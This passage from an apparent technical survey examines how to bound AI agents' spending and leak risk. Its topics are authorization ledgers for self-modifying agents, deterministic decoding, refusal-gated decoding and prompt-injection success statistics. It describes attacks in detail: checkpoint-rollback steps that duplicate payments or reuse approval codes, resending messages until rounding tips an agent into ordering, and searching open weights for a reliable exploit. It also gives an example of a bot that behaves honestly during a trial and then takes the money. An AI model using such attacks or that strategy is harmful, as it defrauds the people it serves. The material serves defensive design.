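Releasing reserved money when a supplier doesn't reply can lead to overspending, as Zhu and Wang (2026) show in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. For example, two agents are each allowed one payment. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A sends one too, but the reply is lost, so the software treats A as failed and gives A's allowance to B. B spends it, and then A's payment goes through, bringing the total to three payments when only two were allowed.

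The sender can't tell a request that never arrived from a reply that is late, so waiting longer doesn't solve this. The software should keep the money reserved until the supplier confirms what happened, or write it off. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, charges the maximum when it can't determine what a call used. Zhou and Zhang treat it as an open problem whether to release the money, which may allow an extra purchase, or hold it, which may block useful work.

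Stopping an agent doesn't guarantee that its payments stop, because a request it has already made can still go through. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) separates two questions: whether an earlier request can still cause a payment, and which payments have already happened. Its payment service first stops accepting new requests, then closes the accounts only after it has a final outcome for every request on record. Of 864 simulated sequences of events, it resolved 768 and correctly left the other 96 open.

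### Forks: dividing a permission between copies

In the examples so far, every copy has drawn on one stored total. The problem becomes harder when a copy has its own allowance, or when an agent can change its own code and produce new versions of itself. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) presents a protocol for this case.

The protocol keeps all permissions in a ledger outside the agents. Each version of an agent has an entry with its own identity, one parent and an allocation. A separate program, the broker, checks every protected action against the ledger. For any original grant, the ledger maintains this rule:

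money spent by all versions so far + money still available to active versions ≤ original grant

Suppose an agent has spent $100 of a $500 grant and then forks into two copies. If both inherited the remaining $400, total spending could reach $900. The protocol requires the copies to divide the $400, for example into $250 and $150. In a single transaction, the ledger checks the division, activates both copies and deactivates the original, which can't keep a share.

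Software that divides budgets needs to check for invalid inputs. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, accepted negative amounts, so an agent with $500 could give a copy -$100 and end up with $600. Its developers have since fixed this.

Some permissions, such as permission to issue refunds, don't get used up. Zhu and Wang's general model counts how many versions hold each such permission, but their working prototype allows only one active version to hold it. With the prototype, two copies of the purchasing agent could both place orders only if the company defined separate permissions, such as one for each supplier.

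### Replacement by a new version

When the company replaces its agent with a new version, it could activate the new one and then shut down the old one. If the system crashed between the two steps, both versions could spend the same money. Shutting down the old version first risks leaving no active agent.

The protocol switches from the old version to the new one in a single transaction. Before that, the new version has no authority. A party that its proposer doesn't control must approve it, and the ledger reserves the money it will receive. The old version can't start new spending while the reservation stands. The new version receives only what is left. In one test, the old version had used 90 of 100 tokens, so its successor could use only the last 10.

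If the company revokes a version's authority, the broker also refuses later requests from every version descended from it. A descendant can continue only under a new grant from an independent source.

The protocol passes on permissions, not duties, so a promise such as the Friday report still needs its own entry in a registry.

### Rollback to a saved state

Many agent systems save checkpoints so that operators can return an agent to an earlier state after an error. A checkpoint restores the agent's memory but can't undo a payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how an attacker could exploit this:

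1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer.
3. The agent asks Bob's server for a receipt, and Bob sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent.
4. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer.
5. The agent sends the money again with a different reference number, so the bank treats it as a new payment.

In a simulated bank, all ten restored runs made a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. Banks use reference numbers to catch repeated requests, but this works only if the repeated request has the same number. An ordinary program can save the number and send it again, whereas a model may write a new one.

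A rollback can also revive a permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use approval code. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rolls the agent back to the moment when it received the code, then tells it to delete another customer's data. When the server checked only that the code was genuine, the second deletion succeeded in both of the researchers' tests. The server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used codes.

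Zhu and Wang's protocol treats a rollback as a replacement. The company can bring back the old code, but the ledger gives it a new identity and requires a new approval. The rollback does not restore money that earlier versions spent, and revocations remain in force.

This works only if nobody rolls back the ledger as well. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported bug in Vault, a program for storing passwords and access codes, in which a used single-use code became valid again after someone restored the database from a backup. Similarly, if a company restores its ledger from last night's backup, the ledger could show money its agents have spent since then as still available.

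### What the protocol assumes and how its authors tested it

Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol conserves authority under ten assumptions. Among other things, every protected action must pass through the broker, and nobody can forge an identity or an approval. The ledger must list every version's parent and never lose or reverse a record. The company must also know which approvers are independent of the party proposing a change.

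They tested a prototype on 32 cases, of which it should allow 14 and refuse 18. They also applied four simpler rules to the same cases:

| Rule | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|
| Accept requests while the agent's session is valid | 14 |
| Require new authorization after any change to the agent | 18 |
| Refuse requests that depend on a revoked delegation | 23 |
| Check each new version separately against its parent's limits | 29 |
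| Full protocol | 32 |

*Results on 32 cases, from Zhu and Wang.*

The rule that checks each version separately did well on most cases but allowed two copies to inherit the same budget. Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves and designed the protocol to handle them, so its perfect score shows that the prototype works as intended, but not how often these failures happen in practice or whether an attacker could find others.

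The researchers also stopped the prototype at 16 points during a replacement, and it always recovered with exactly one active version. They then connected it to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both tests, the prototype activated a new version and refused a request from the old one. But the Darwin Gödel Machine didn't evolve by itself, because the researchers wrote the single change to its code. The prototype doesn't verify signatures or check who is sending a command, although the proof assumes that these checks happen.

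### The cost of a shared store

Every order now has to wait for the shared store. In *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, blocking a reused payment token took about 135 milliseconds, while rejecting an invalid token, which didn't require a database lookup, took about 20 milliseconds. The delay matters little for office purchases, but orders that draw on the same total have to be processed one at a time. If each reservation took 100 milliseconds, the system could process at most ten orders per second against that total.

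The larger problem arises when instances can't reach the store. Suppose $100 remains in the budget and a network failure separates two offices. If both offices can still spend it, the company may spend $200, but if neither can, work stops. Zhu and Wang's paper on delegated budgets proves that this conflict is unavoidable, and that an office can safely keep spending during the failure only if it received its own share beforehand.

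Dividing the money in advance makes it harder to use. If ten instances get $50 each, one instance can't buy a $60 chair even if the other nine have spent nothing. In Khan's experiment, splitting 60 units among three agents left each with 20, less than the 31 it had to reserve, so none could make a call. With 100 units, all three could proceed. Fixed shares work well when needs are predictable. In one of Heng's tests, giving one agent 14 commands and another 6 kept all five teams within their limit of 20.

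The company can also combine the two approaches by giving each office a small reserve for emergencies and keeping the rest in the shared store. During a failure, the offices could buy urgent supplies but would have to postpone larger orders.

### Copies and identities outside the store

A shared store can't limit a copy that doesn't use it. If an employee runs another copy of the agent with a company credit card, the store's total won't include that copy's orders. Nandi and colleagues show that no check of the records can reveal such a payment, because the records look the same whether or not it happened. The company can reduce the risk by letting only the payment service hold the card details.

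Fixed state outside the model doesn't help with a promise made on behalf of the model itself. Other companies may run the same model, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public. A company can promise that its own deployment will spend at most $500, but it can't bind copies run by others.

A related problem arises when one actor controls several identities. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, notes that colluding agents can divide their actions among identities while each stays within its limit. The company can avoid this for its own budget by attaching the limit to the bank account that pays, so creating more agents doesn't raise the limit. A supplier that offers each customer one discount has a harder task because it must work out whether two agents represent the same buyer. Similarly, Zhu and Wang's protocol can require approval from someone outside the proposer's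 control, but it relies on a list of who controls whom and can't detect a connection that the list omits.

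## Fixed decoding and what it leaves variable

A shared ledger can limit what many instances spend, but each instance still draws its replies at random. Two instances of the purchasing agent can receive the same forged message about an emergency, and one may refuse the $700 order while the other places it. Fixed decoding removes this difference by making the same context always produce the same output. This stops an attacker from succeeding by sending the same message repeatedly until one attempt works, but it doesn't stop a message that works every time.

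### Temperature, greedy decoding and seeds

The temperature T changes the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and then rescales them so that they add up to 1. For the three words in Goldstein's example, this gives:

| Temperature | "dull" | "fascinating" | "irrelevant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
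| 0.5 | 47.1% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the likeliest token each time. This is greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which does not always produce the most likely kind of reply. Suppose the agent's answer to the forged message begins with "Ordering" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "Unfortunately" 30%, and that the agent places the order after "Ordering" and refuses after the other two. It then refuses 60% of the time under sampling but places the order every time under greedy decoding.

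Fixed decoding can also keep the random draw and make it repeatable. Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. SGLang, an open-source program for running models on servers, computes random noise from the seed, adds it to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, *LLM-42*, 2026). The same context and seed then give the same token.

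Fixing the seed does not make bad replies rarer on average. If a sampled agent breaks its limit in 1% of draws in every context, the same agent with a fixed seed breaks it every time in about 1% of contexts and never in the others. If the service lets users choose the seed, an attacker can effectively sample again by sending the same context with many seeds.

### Eighty answers to one request

A model run at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same request, though it should give only one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, posted by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, contains the best-known demonstration. Given the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the open model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

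All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. From the 103rd token, 992 replies gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4:

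- From left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with each of the other 4s, so the total is 1000.
- In two halves, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000 and 4 + 4 = 8. Adding these gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

The operations that a model uses to produce text don't normally depend on which of the chip's parallel processors finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip (GPU) and got identical results. Many engineers had blamed the changing order on the processors, which may finish in a different sequence each time.

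A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the order of addition can change with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. The software splits each long sum between processors when there are only a few requests, so that none sits idle, but it can give each processor whole sums when there are many. The numbers for the same request can therefore be added in a different order at busy and quiet times, even though no other user's text enters the calculation.

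A tiny rounding difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, rounding can reverse their order. The chosen word then becomes part of the context, so the rest of the reply can change too. Gond and colleagues saw this when they ran requests first alone and then alongside others. Replies usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most differed again almost at once.

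The same effect gives an attacker a few extra chances against a purchasing agent that uses greedy decoding. If "refuse" only just beats "order" in some context, the attacker can resend the message at different times of day until rounding puts "order" ahead. Resending doesn't help when "refuse" wins by a wide margin.

### The repair and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. The researchers rewrote the three operations in the model that involve long sums, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the fix later that month.

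The repair makes models slower because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each sum. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repaired version, and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Gond and colleagues found that one user's need for a fixed reply can slow down everyone else in the batch. They ran 11 requests at once, of which only one needed fixed output:

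| Method | Tokens per second, all requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary software | 931 |
| SGLang's batch-invariant mode | 415 |
| LLM-42 | 911 |

*Throughput with 11 requests, from Gond and colleagues.*

The LLM-42 system first generates tokens normally, at full speed. It then rechecks them in groups of fixed size, so that the additions in the check always happen in the same order. If the check produces a different token, LLM-42 discards everything after that point and continues from the checked version. Requests that don't need fixed output skip the check, and for all other requests the user sees only checked tokens.

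When thousands of requests were waiting and all needed fixed output, SGLang's batch-invariant mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its ordinary mode. LLM-42 was faster than the batch-invariant mode in every one of these workloads except one, in which it was 6% slower.

CoRun (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast ordinary operations and fixes the batch size instead. It reads each user's request separately, then generates replies in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. On three large models, it processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant software, which had cut throughput by up to 74%. CoRun works poorly when traffic is light. With only one real request, it was slower than the batch-invariant software once the batch had more than 64 places.

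The two groups disagree about LLM-42. Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant software when every request needed fixed output. They attribute this to frequent checks when many requests run at once. LLM-42 also discarded about 18% of tokens on Qwen3-8B but 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. A rounding difference in that model may change which parts run. Gond and colleagues tested only one small model, which doesn't have this design.

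LLM-42 looks like the better fit for a company whose purchasing agent shares a server with other work, since few of the server's requests need fixed output. CoRun suits large jobs such as testing a model on thousands of prompts.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that CoRun's output doesn't depend on other requests, their order of arrival or a request's place in the batch. They tested this on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per reply, whereas the Feynman replies didn't split until the 103rd token. The proof assumes that the model, settings, hardware, software and division of work between chips stay the same. A company that rents a model from a provider may not control any of these. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results, and that it provided an identifier to help users notice changes to the system.

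### What a fixed reply gains

With true fixed decoding, the model becomes a function of its context. For every context x, the probability that it keeps a commitment is either 0 or 1, so sampling noise disappears. Suppose that the agent's reply to a forged message depends on one token, which is either "refuse" or "order":

| Probability of "refuse" | Sampled agent, one attempt | Sampled agent, 100 attempts | Greedy agent, any number of attempts |
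|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 37% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | under 0.1% | 100% |
| 40% | 40% | under 0.1% | 0% |

*Chance that the agent refuses every attempt with the same context.*

The gain is large in the first two rows. A sampled agent that refuses 99% of the time will probably give in at least once in 100 attempts, by the formula for repeated draws, whereas the greedy agent never does. In the last row, the greedy agent places the order on the first attempt.

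Worst-case strength is the minimum over all contexts, so one row like the last makes it 0. In the earlier forged finance message example, the sampled agent kept its limit with 2% probability. Under greedy decoding, that would most likely become 0%. The attacker can still search for a context where the limit fails by changing the wording, since each new version is a new attempt.

Fixed decoding makes a successful attack more useful to the attacker because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, the exploit becomes reliably reproducible. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can search for a context that works on a private copy and then send the company a single message, so the company would see no earlier failed attempts to warn it. A different chip or software version could still change the result if the top candidate tokens were nearly tied.

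Reproducible failures help the company too. It can rerun the recorded context of a bad order, get exactly the same reply, and check whether changing the instructions fixes the error. But it has to record the whole context. If the agent reads a clock or checks a supplier's current price, the next run has a different context, and fixed decoding doesn't guarantee what the agent will do.

### Fixed refusals with varied text

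A company may want its agent to refuse consistently but write varied emails. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, developed a way to do this for harmful requests. Their method works as follows:

1. The software starts a greedy reply and compares its first tokens with a list of ways in which the model tends to begin a refusal, such as "I'm sorry".
2. If the reply stops matching the list, the software throws it away and samples a new reply from the original request.
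3. If the reply keeps matching, the software completes it greedily and returns the refusal.

The tests covered seven open models and 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model ought to refuse. At temperature 2, which makes text much more varied, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, while the new method preserved 98.3%. It added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical time for a reply that wasn't a refusal, and at least 98.1% of such replies still came from ordinary sampling.

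The benefit was larger against repeated attempts. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that a model had refused under greedy decoding and drew ten samples for each. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal. With their method, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

Most of the remaining failures began with a refusal that the software didn't recognize. For Qwen2.5-7B, the software missed 20.3% of greedy refusals, often because the model used unfamiliar wording. When it missed one, it sampled a new reply, and about a fifth of those replies weren't refusals. The method also gives no protection when the greedy reply complies with a harmful request, so an attacker can still search for such a request. Howard and colleagues describe their result as empirical and not a formal guarantee, partly because it depends on the greedy reply being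 repeatable.

The purchasing agent could use a simpler version of this idea. The software could use greedy decoding for the agent's "yes" or "no" on each order and sampling for the text of its emails. The software then wouldn't have to recognize a refusal from its wording, although a forged message could still reliably produce a "yes".

### The case against greedy tests

Joshi and colleagues argue that fixed decoding makes models look safer than they are. If the most likely reply to a prompt is harmless but 1% of sampled replies are harmful, a greedy test detects no risk. If the deployed model samples 16 replies, there is about a 15% chance that at least one is harmful. They call this an illusion of robustness and suggest that it grows as models become more capable.

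Captions in their paper describe the values in key tables as simulated, so the paper is better read as an argument than as a measurement. Howard and colleagues' ten-sample test provides the measured evidence it lacks, at least for high temperatures. A greedy test would have counted all of those prompts as refusals.

The objection is strongest when a company tests its model with greedy decoding and then deploys it with sampling. If the company deploys the same greedy system it tested, the tests show exactly what the agent will do in the tested contexts, but they don't show with certainty what it will do in any other context.

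Sampling during tests is useful even then, because it shows how close the agent came to failing. A greedy test gives the same result whether "refuse" has a probability of 51% or 99.9%. Sampling would quickly distinguish the two cases, and the company could look more closely at the first, where a small change of wording might make the agent place the order.

Joshi and colleagues also object that greedy decoding makes models worse at reasoning. People often improve a model's answers by sampling several solutions and taking the most common result, which doesn't help if every solution is the same. But the company could get repeatable output without greedy decoding by sampling ten solutions with ten fixed seeds. The solutions would differ from each other, and the company would get the same ten whenever it ran the context again.

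### Ruling out strings

Constrained decoding addresses a different problem from fixed decoding. The company specifies which strings the model may produce, for example with a grammar for order forms. Before each token, the software sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a permitted string to zero. It then selects one of the remaining tokens, greedily or by sampling.

If the grammar allows only prices from $0 to $500, the model can't write a price of $700 on the form in any context or on any draw. The worst-case strength of that rule is 1 if the software applies the grammar correctly. Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee this, because it allows every string and only returns the same one each time. Two runs under constrained decoding can still produce different orders within the limit.

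A grammar controls only what the agent writes on the form, which may not match what the chairs really cost, so the company still needs a guard that checks the actual order.

Constrained decoding can also create errors. Suppose the model writes a price one digit at a time and would otherwise write $700. After "70", the grammar rules out another zero, so the model may finish the form with a price of $70. A guard would have rejected the order and let the agent try again. The company should at least include "no order" among the permitted strings, since a model that can write only valid orders cannot decline to place one.

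### The absent-minded driver

Fixed decoding can make an agent do worse even when nobody is attacking it. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who has to take the second exit from a highway to get home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1).

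The driver can't tell the two exits apart and can't remember having passed one. A model is in the same position if two of its instances receive identical contexts at different stages of a task.

A driver who makes a fixed choice must do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting means leaving at the first exit, for a payoff of 0, while always continuing leads to the motel, for a payoff of 1. The highest payoff from a fixed choice is therefore 1, and no fixed choice gets the driver home.

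Now suppose that the driver continues with probability p at each exit, with a new random draw each time. The probability of leaving at the first exit is 1 − p, of leaving at the second is p(1 − p), and of reaching the motel is p². The expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero when p = 2/3. The payoff is then 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Even tossing a coin at each exit earns 1.25, so the driver does better by choosing at random.

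The draws at the two exits have to be separate. If the driver tosses one coin in the bar and uses the result at both exits, his payoff is either 0 or 1, so his average can't exceed 1. A model with a fixed seed has the same limitation, because it makes the same choice at both exits if it receives the same context and seed.

Finally, suppose the car has a counter that goes up by one each time the car passes an exit. The driver continues when the counter shows 0 and exits when it shows 1, which earns 4 every time. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such devices by assumption to study what happens without them. The counter makes the two situations look different, so a fixed rule is enough.

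| Driver's method | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Best fixed choice | 1 |
| Continue with probability 2/3 at each exit | 4/3 |
| Fixed rule with an external counter | 4 |

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that randomizing can beat every fixed plan only when a decision-maker may face the same situation twice in a single run without knowing it. This should have little effect on most real agents, because a date or a log of earlier steps in the context is enough to tell the two situations apart.

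The example also shows how abandoning a good plan can seem worthwhile. Without randomness or a counter, the best plan is to continue at both exits. But a driver who reaches an exit while following this plan might reason that the exit is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would then seem to be worth 2 on average, and continuing 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when acting, but argue that a careful analysis removes the inconsistency. With a counter, this problem doesn't arise, because the driver knows which exit it is.

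### Determinism and memory

Determinism and stored state solve different problems. If two instances of the purchasing agent receive identical requests for $300 worth of chairs, greedy decoding guarantees only that they both place the order or both refuse. Allowing the first order and refusing the second requires a shared running total of spending.

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) measure the value of memory by dividing the payoff a player can get with perfect recall by the payoff without it. For the absent-minded driver, the ratio is 4 divided by 4/3, or 3. They show that when a player faces no opponents, forgetting can cause a loss only through situations that repeat without the player's knowledge, as on the highway, or through chance events outside the player's control.

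Memory can do harm when other players are involved. In Berker and colleagues' example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an investment bot with her money after a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, cheating could get it caught during the trial, and it would never receive the money. It therefore has a reason to behave honestly throughout, and Alice has a reason to trust it. If the bot remembers the trial, its best plan is to behave well until the trial ends and then take the money. Alice expects this and doesn't invest, so both end up worse off.

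The bot's lack of memory had worked as a commitment, so a company that adds stored state to its agent has to decide which parts of the system can read it. The guard needs the running total to enforce the spending limit, but the agent doesn't need a record of which orders are tests and which are real.

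## Limiting attempts and detecting a search for a failing context

Under fixed decoding, an attacker gains nothing by sending the purchasing agent the same message again, but can still change the wording. Rewording doesn't help against a guard on the order tool that refuses a $700 order every time, so the company doesn't need to count attempts. But suppose the agent has also promised not to reveal the highest price the company would pay for a batch of chairs. The agent could reveal the figure indirectly in more ways than any fixed rule would recognize, so this promise depends on the model. The company can limit how many attempts a supplier gets and watch for signs that someone is searching for a context that makes the agent reveal it.

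### A budget of attempts

Suppose the agent reveals its maximum price with probability p each time a supplier tries to extract it, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one leak in n attempts is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. To keep that chance at or below d, the company can allow at most

n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded down. If p is 0.1% and the company accepts a total risk of 1%, the result is 10.05, so it can allow ten attempts. For small values, n is close to d divided by p.

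| Failure rate per attempt | Total risk of 1% | Total risk of 10% | Total risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 105 | 692 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,053 | 6,931 |

*Number of attempts the company can allow.*

The limit on attempts has to cover the whole period in which the price is secret. A limit of ten attempts a day allows 3,650 in a year, which makes the chance of a leak 97%.

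Banks also limit attempts by blocking a card after three wrong PINs. Three guesses at a random four-digit PIN give a thief a 0.03% chance of success. Each wrong guess rules out only one of the 10,000 possible PINs, whereas a refusal from a language model can reveal much more information.

### Weak contexts and attackers who learn

A budget based on the average failure rate is unreliable if p differs between contexts. Suppose that one wording in ten makes the agent leak the price 1% of the time and the others never do, so the average is still 0.1%. A supplier who picks a wording at random and sends it 1,000 times to a sampled agent succeeds about 10% of the time, because that is the chance of picking the weak wording. The formula gives 63%. But a supplier who already knows the weak wording has a 9.6% chance of success within ten attempts, instead of the 1% the company planned for.

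An attempt budget is even less reliable when the attacker can learn from refusals. Suppose that only one of 1,000 wordings works, and that it works every time. Ten random tries have a 1% chance of finding it. If each refusal gives a hint that rules out half of the remaining wordings, about two are left after nine refusals, and the tenth attempt has a roughly even chance of succeeding.

Real failure rates can be very uneven. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reports 200 attacks on each of 14 computer tasks. Only 0.54% of the attacks succeeded, but all the successes were on one task, where about 7.5% of attacks worked. A company that relied on the average would allow 19 attempts to keep the total risk at or below 10%. On the weak task, if each attempt had a 7.5% chance, at least one of the 19 would succeed about 77% of the time.

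### Measured success rates

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition in which 464 participants tried to make agents do something harmful by hiding instructions in material such as emails and web pages. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of contexts that worked.

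Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, uses successful attacks from such events as a fixed test for other models. Anthropic's Opus 5 card gives attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's later card for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a larger set with newer attacks. For older models, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat gives figures for up to 200 on Claude Opus 4.6.

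| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer attack set | 0.1% | 1.0% (15) | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer attack set | 0.4% | 4.8% (15) | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, older attack set | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, older attack set | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier test | 4.7% | 63% (100) | 99% |
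| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) | over 99.9% |

*Attack success rates, with the number of attempts in brackets. The last column assumes that every attempt has the single-attempt rate.*

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts. Risk that varies between situations would explain this, because in some situations almost every attack fails and extra attempts achieve little. Rounding could account for much of the gap in the first three rows.

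Comparisons between rows need care because the Claude models in the fixed tests ran without their special protections against hidden instructions, while the other companies' models may have had some. Opus 5's rate doubled on the newer attack set, but in that test a safety filter also sent some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

A fixed set also leaves out attackers who adapt to the target. To test against one, Anthropic used an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding tasks. It made 200 attempts on each task. Gray Swan then repeated the test with a stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

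| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

*Share of attempts that succeeded, for models that reason before they answer. Probes check incoming material for hidden instructions.*

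A company that set its budget from the 2.68% for Opus 5 would allow three attempts if it accepted a total risk of 10%, but the stronger attacker usually needed only one. Anthropic describes this test as highly permissive, because the attacker had trained on the same tasks and real attackers rarely know their target so well. For Fable 5.1, every successful attack came from a request that the safety filter had passed to Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

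### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A company might test its agent on 1,000 messages and find no leak, then receive 100,000 messages from suppliers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the worst case in a much larger number of queries. Their method relies on the fact that a query can have a small, measurable chance of causing a failure even if no failure occurs in the test:

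1. Estimate p, the probability of failure, for each test query. The model's own word probabilities can give this directly if the failure is a specific piece of text.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the rarer queries expected in use, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

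The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. In practical terms, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure rate of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the forecast continues in the same way:

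| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Failure rate of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

*An invented example. The last three rows are forecasts.*

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. The method fits its line to only ten queries, so a different test set can change the forecast.

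### Estimating tail risk for one query

The word-probability shortcut doesn't work if many different replies would count as a failure, as with the maximum price. The company would then have to sample replies and count the leaks, which is slow when leaks are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small sample can miss. They sent five open models 313 harmful requests in plain language, with no attempt to trick the models.

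| Model | Harmful reply under greedy decoding | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

*Share of requests that produced a harmful reply, from Angell and colleagues.*

To avoid drawing 10,000 samples for each request, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, and sampled from that version. They weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. A reply that is 100 times more likely from the unsafe version counts as one hundredth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than counting failures directly, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability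 of about 0.01%.

This method requires access to the model's internals, so the company couldn't use it on a model it reaches only through a provider's service. An estimate for one message is also a poor guide to the next, because harmless rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) forecast what a persistent attacker could achieve in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the success rate per attempt varies between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Let U(n) be the share of requests that still haven't worked after n attempts each. For a larger number of attempts N, the forecast is approximately

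U(N) = U(n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests almost never work. Suppose α is 0.4 and 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, about 16% will still not have succeeded. If every request had the same success rate, the figure would be only 0.01%.

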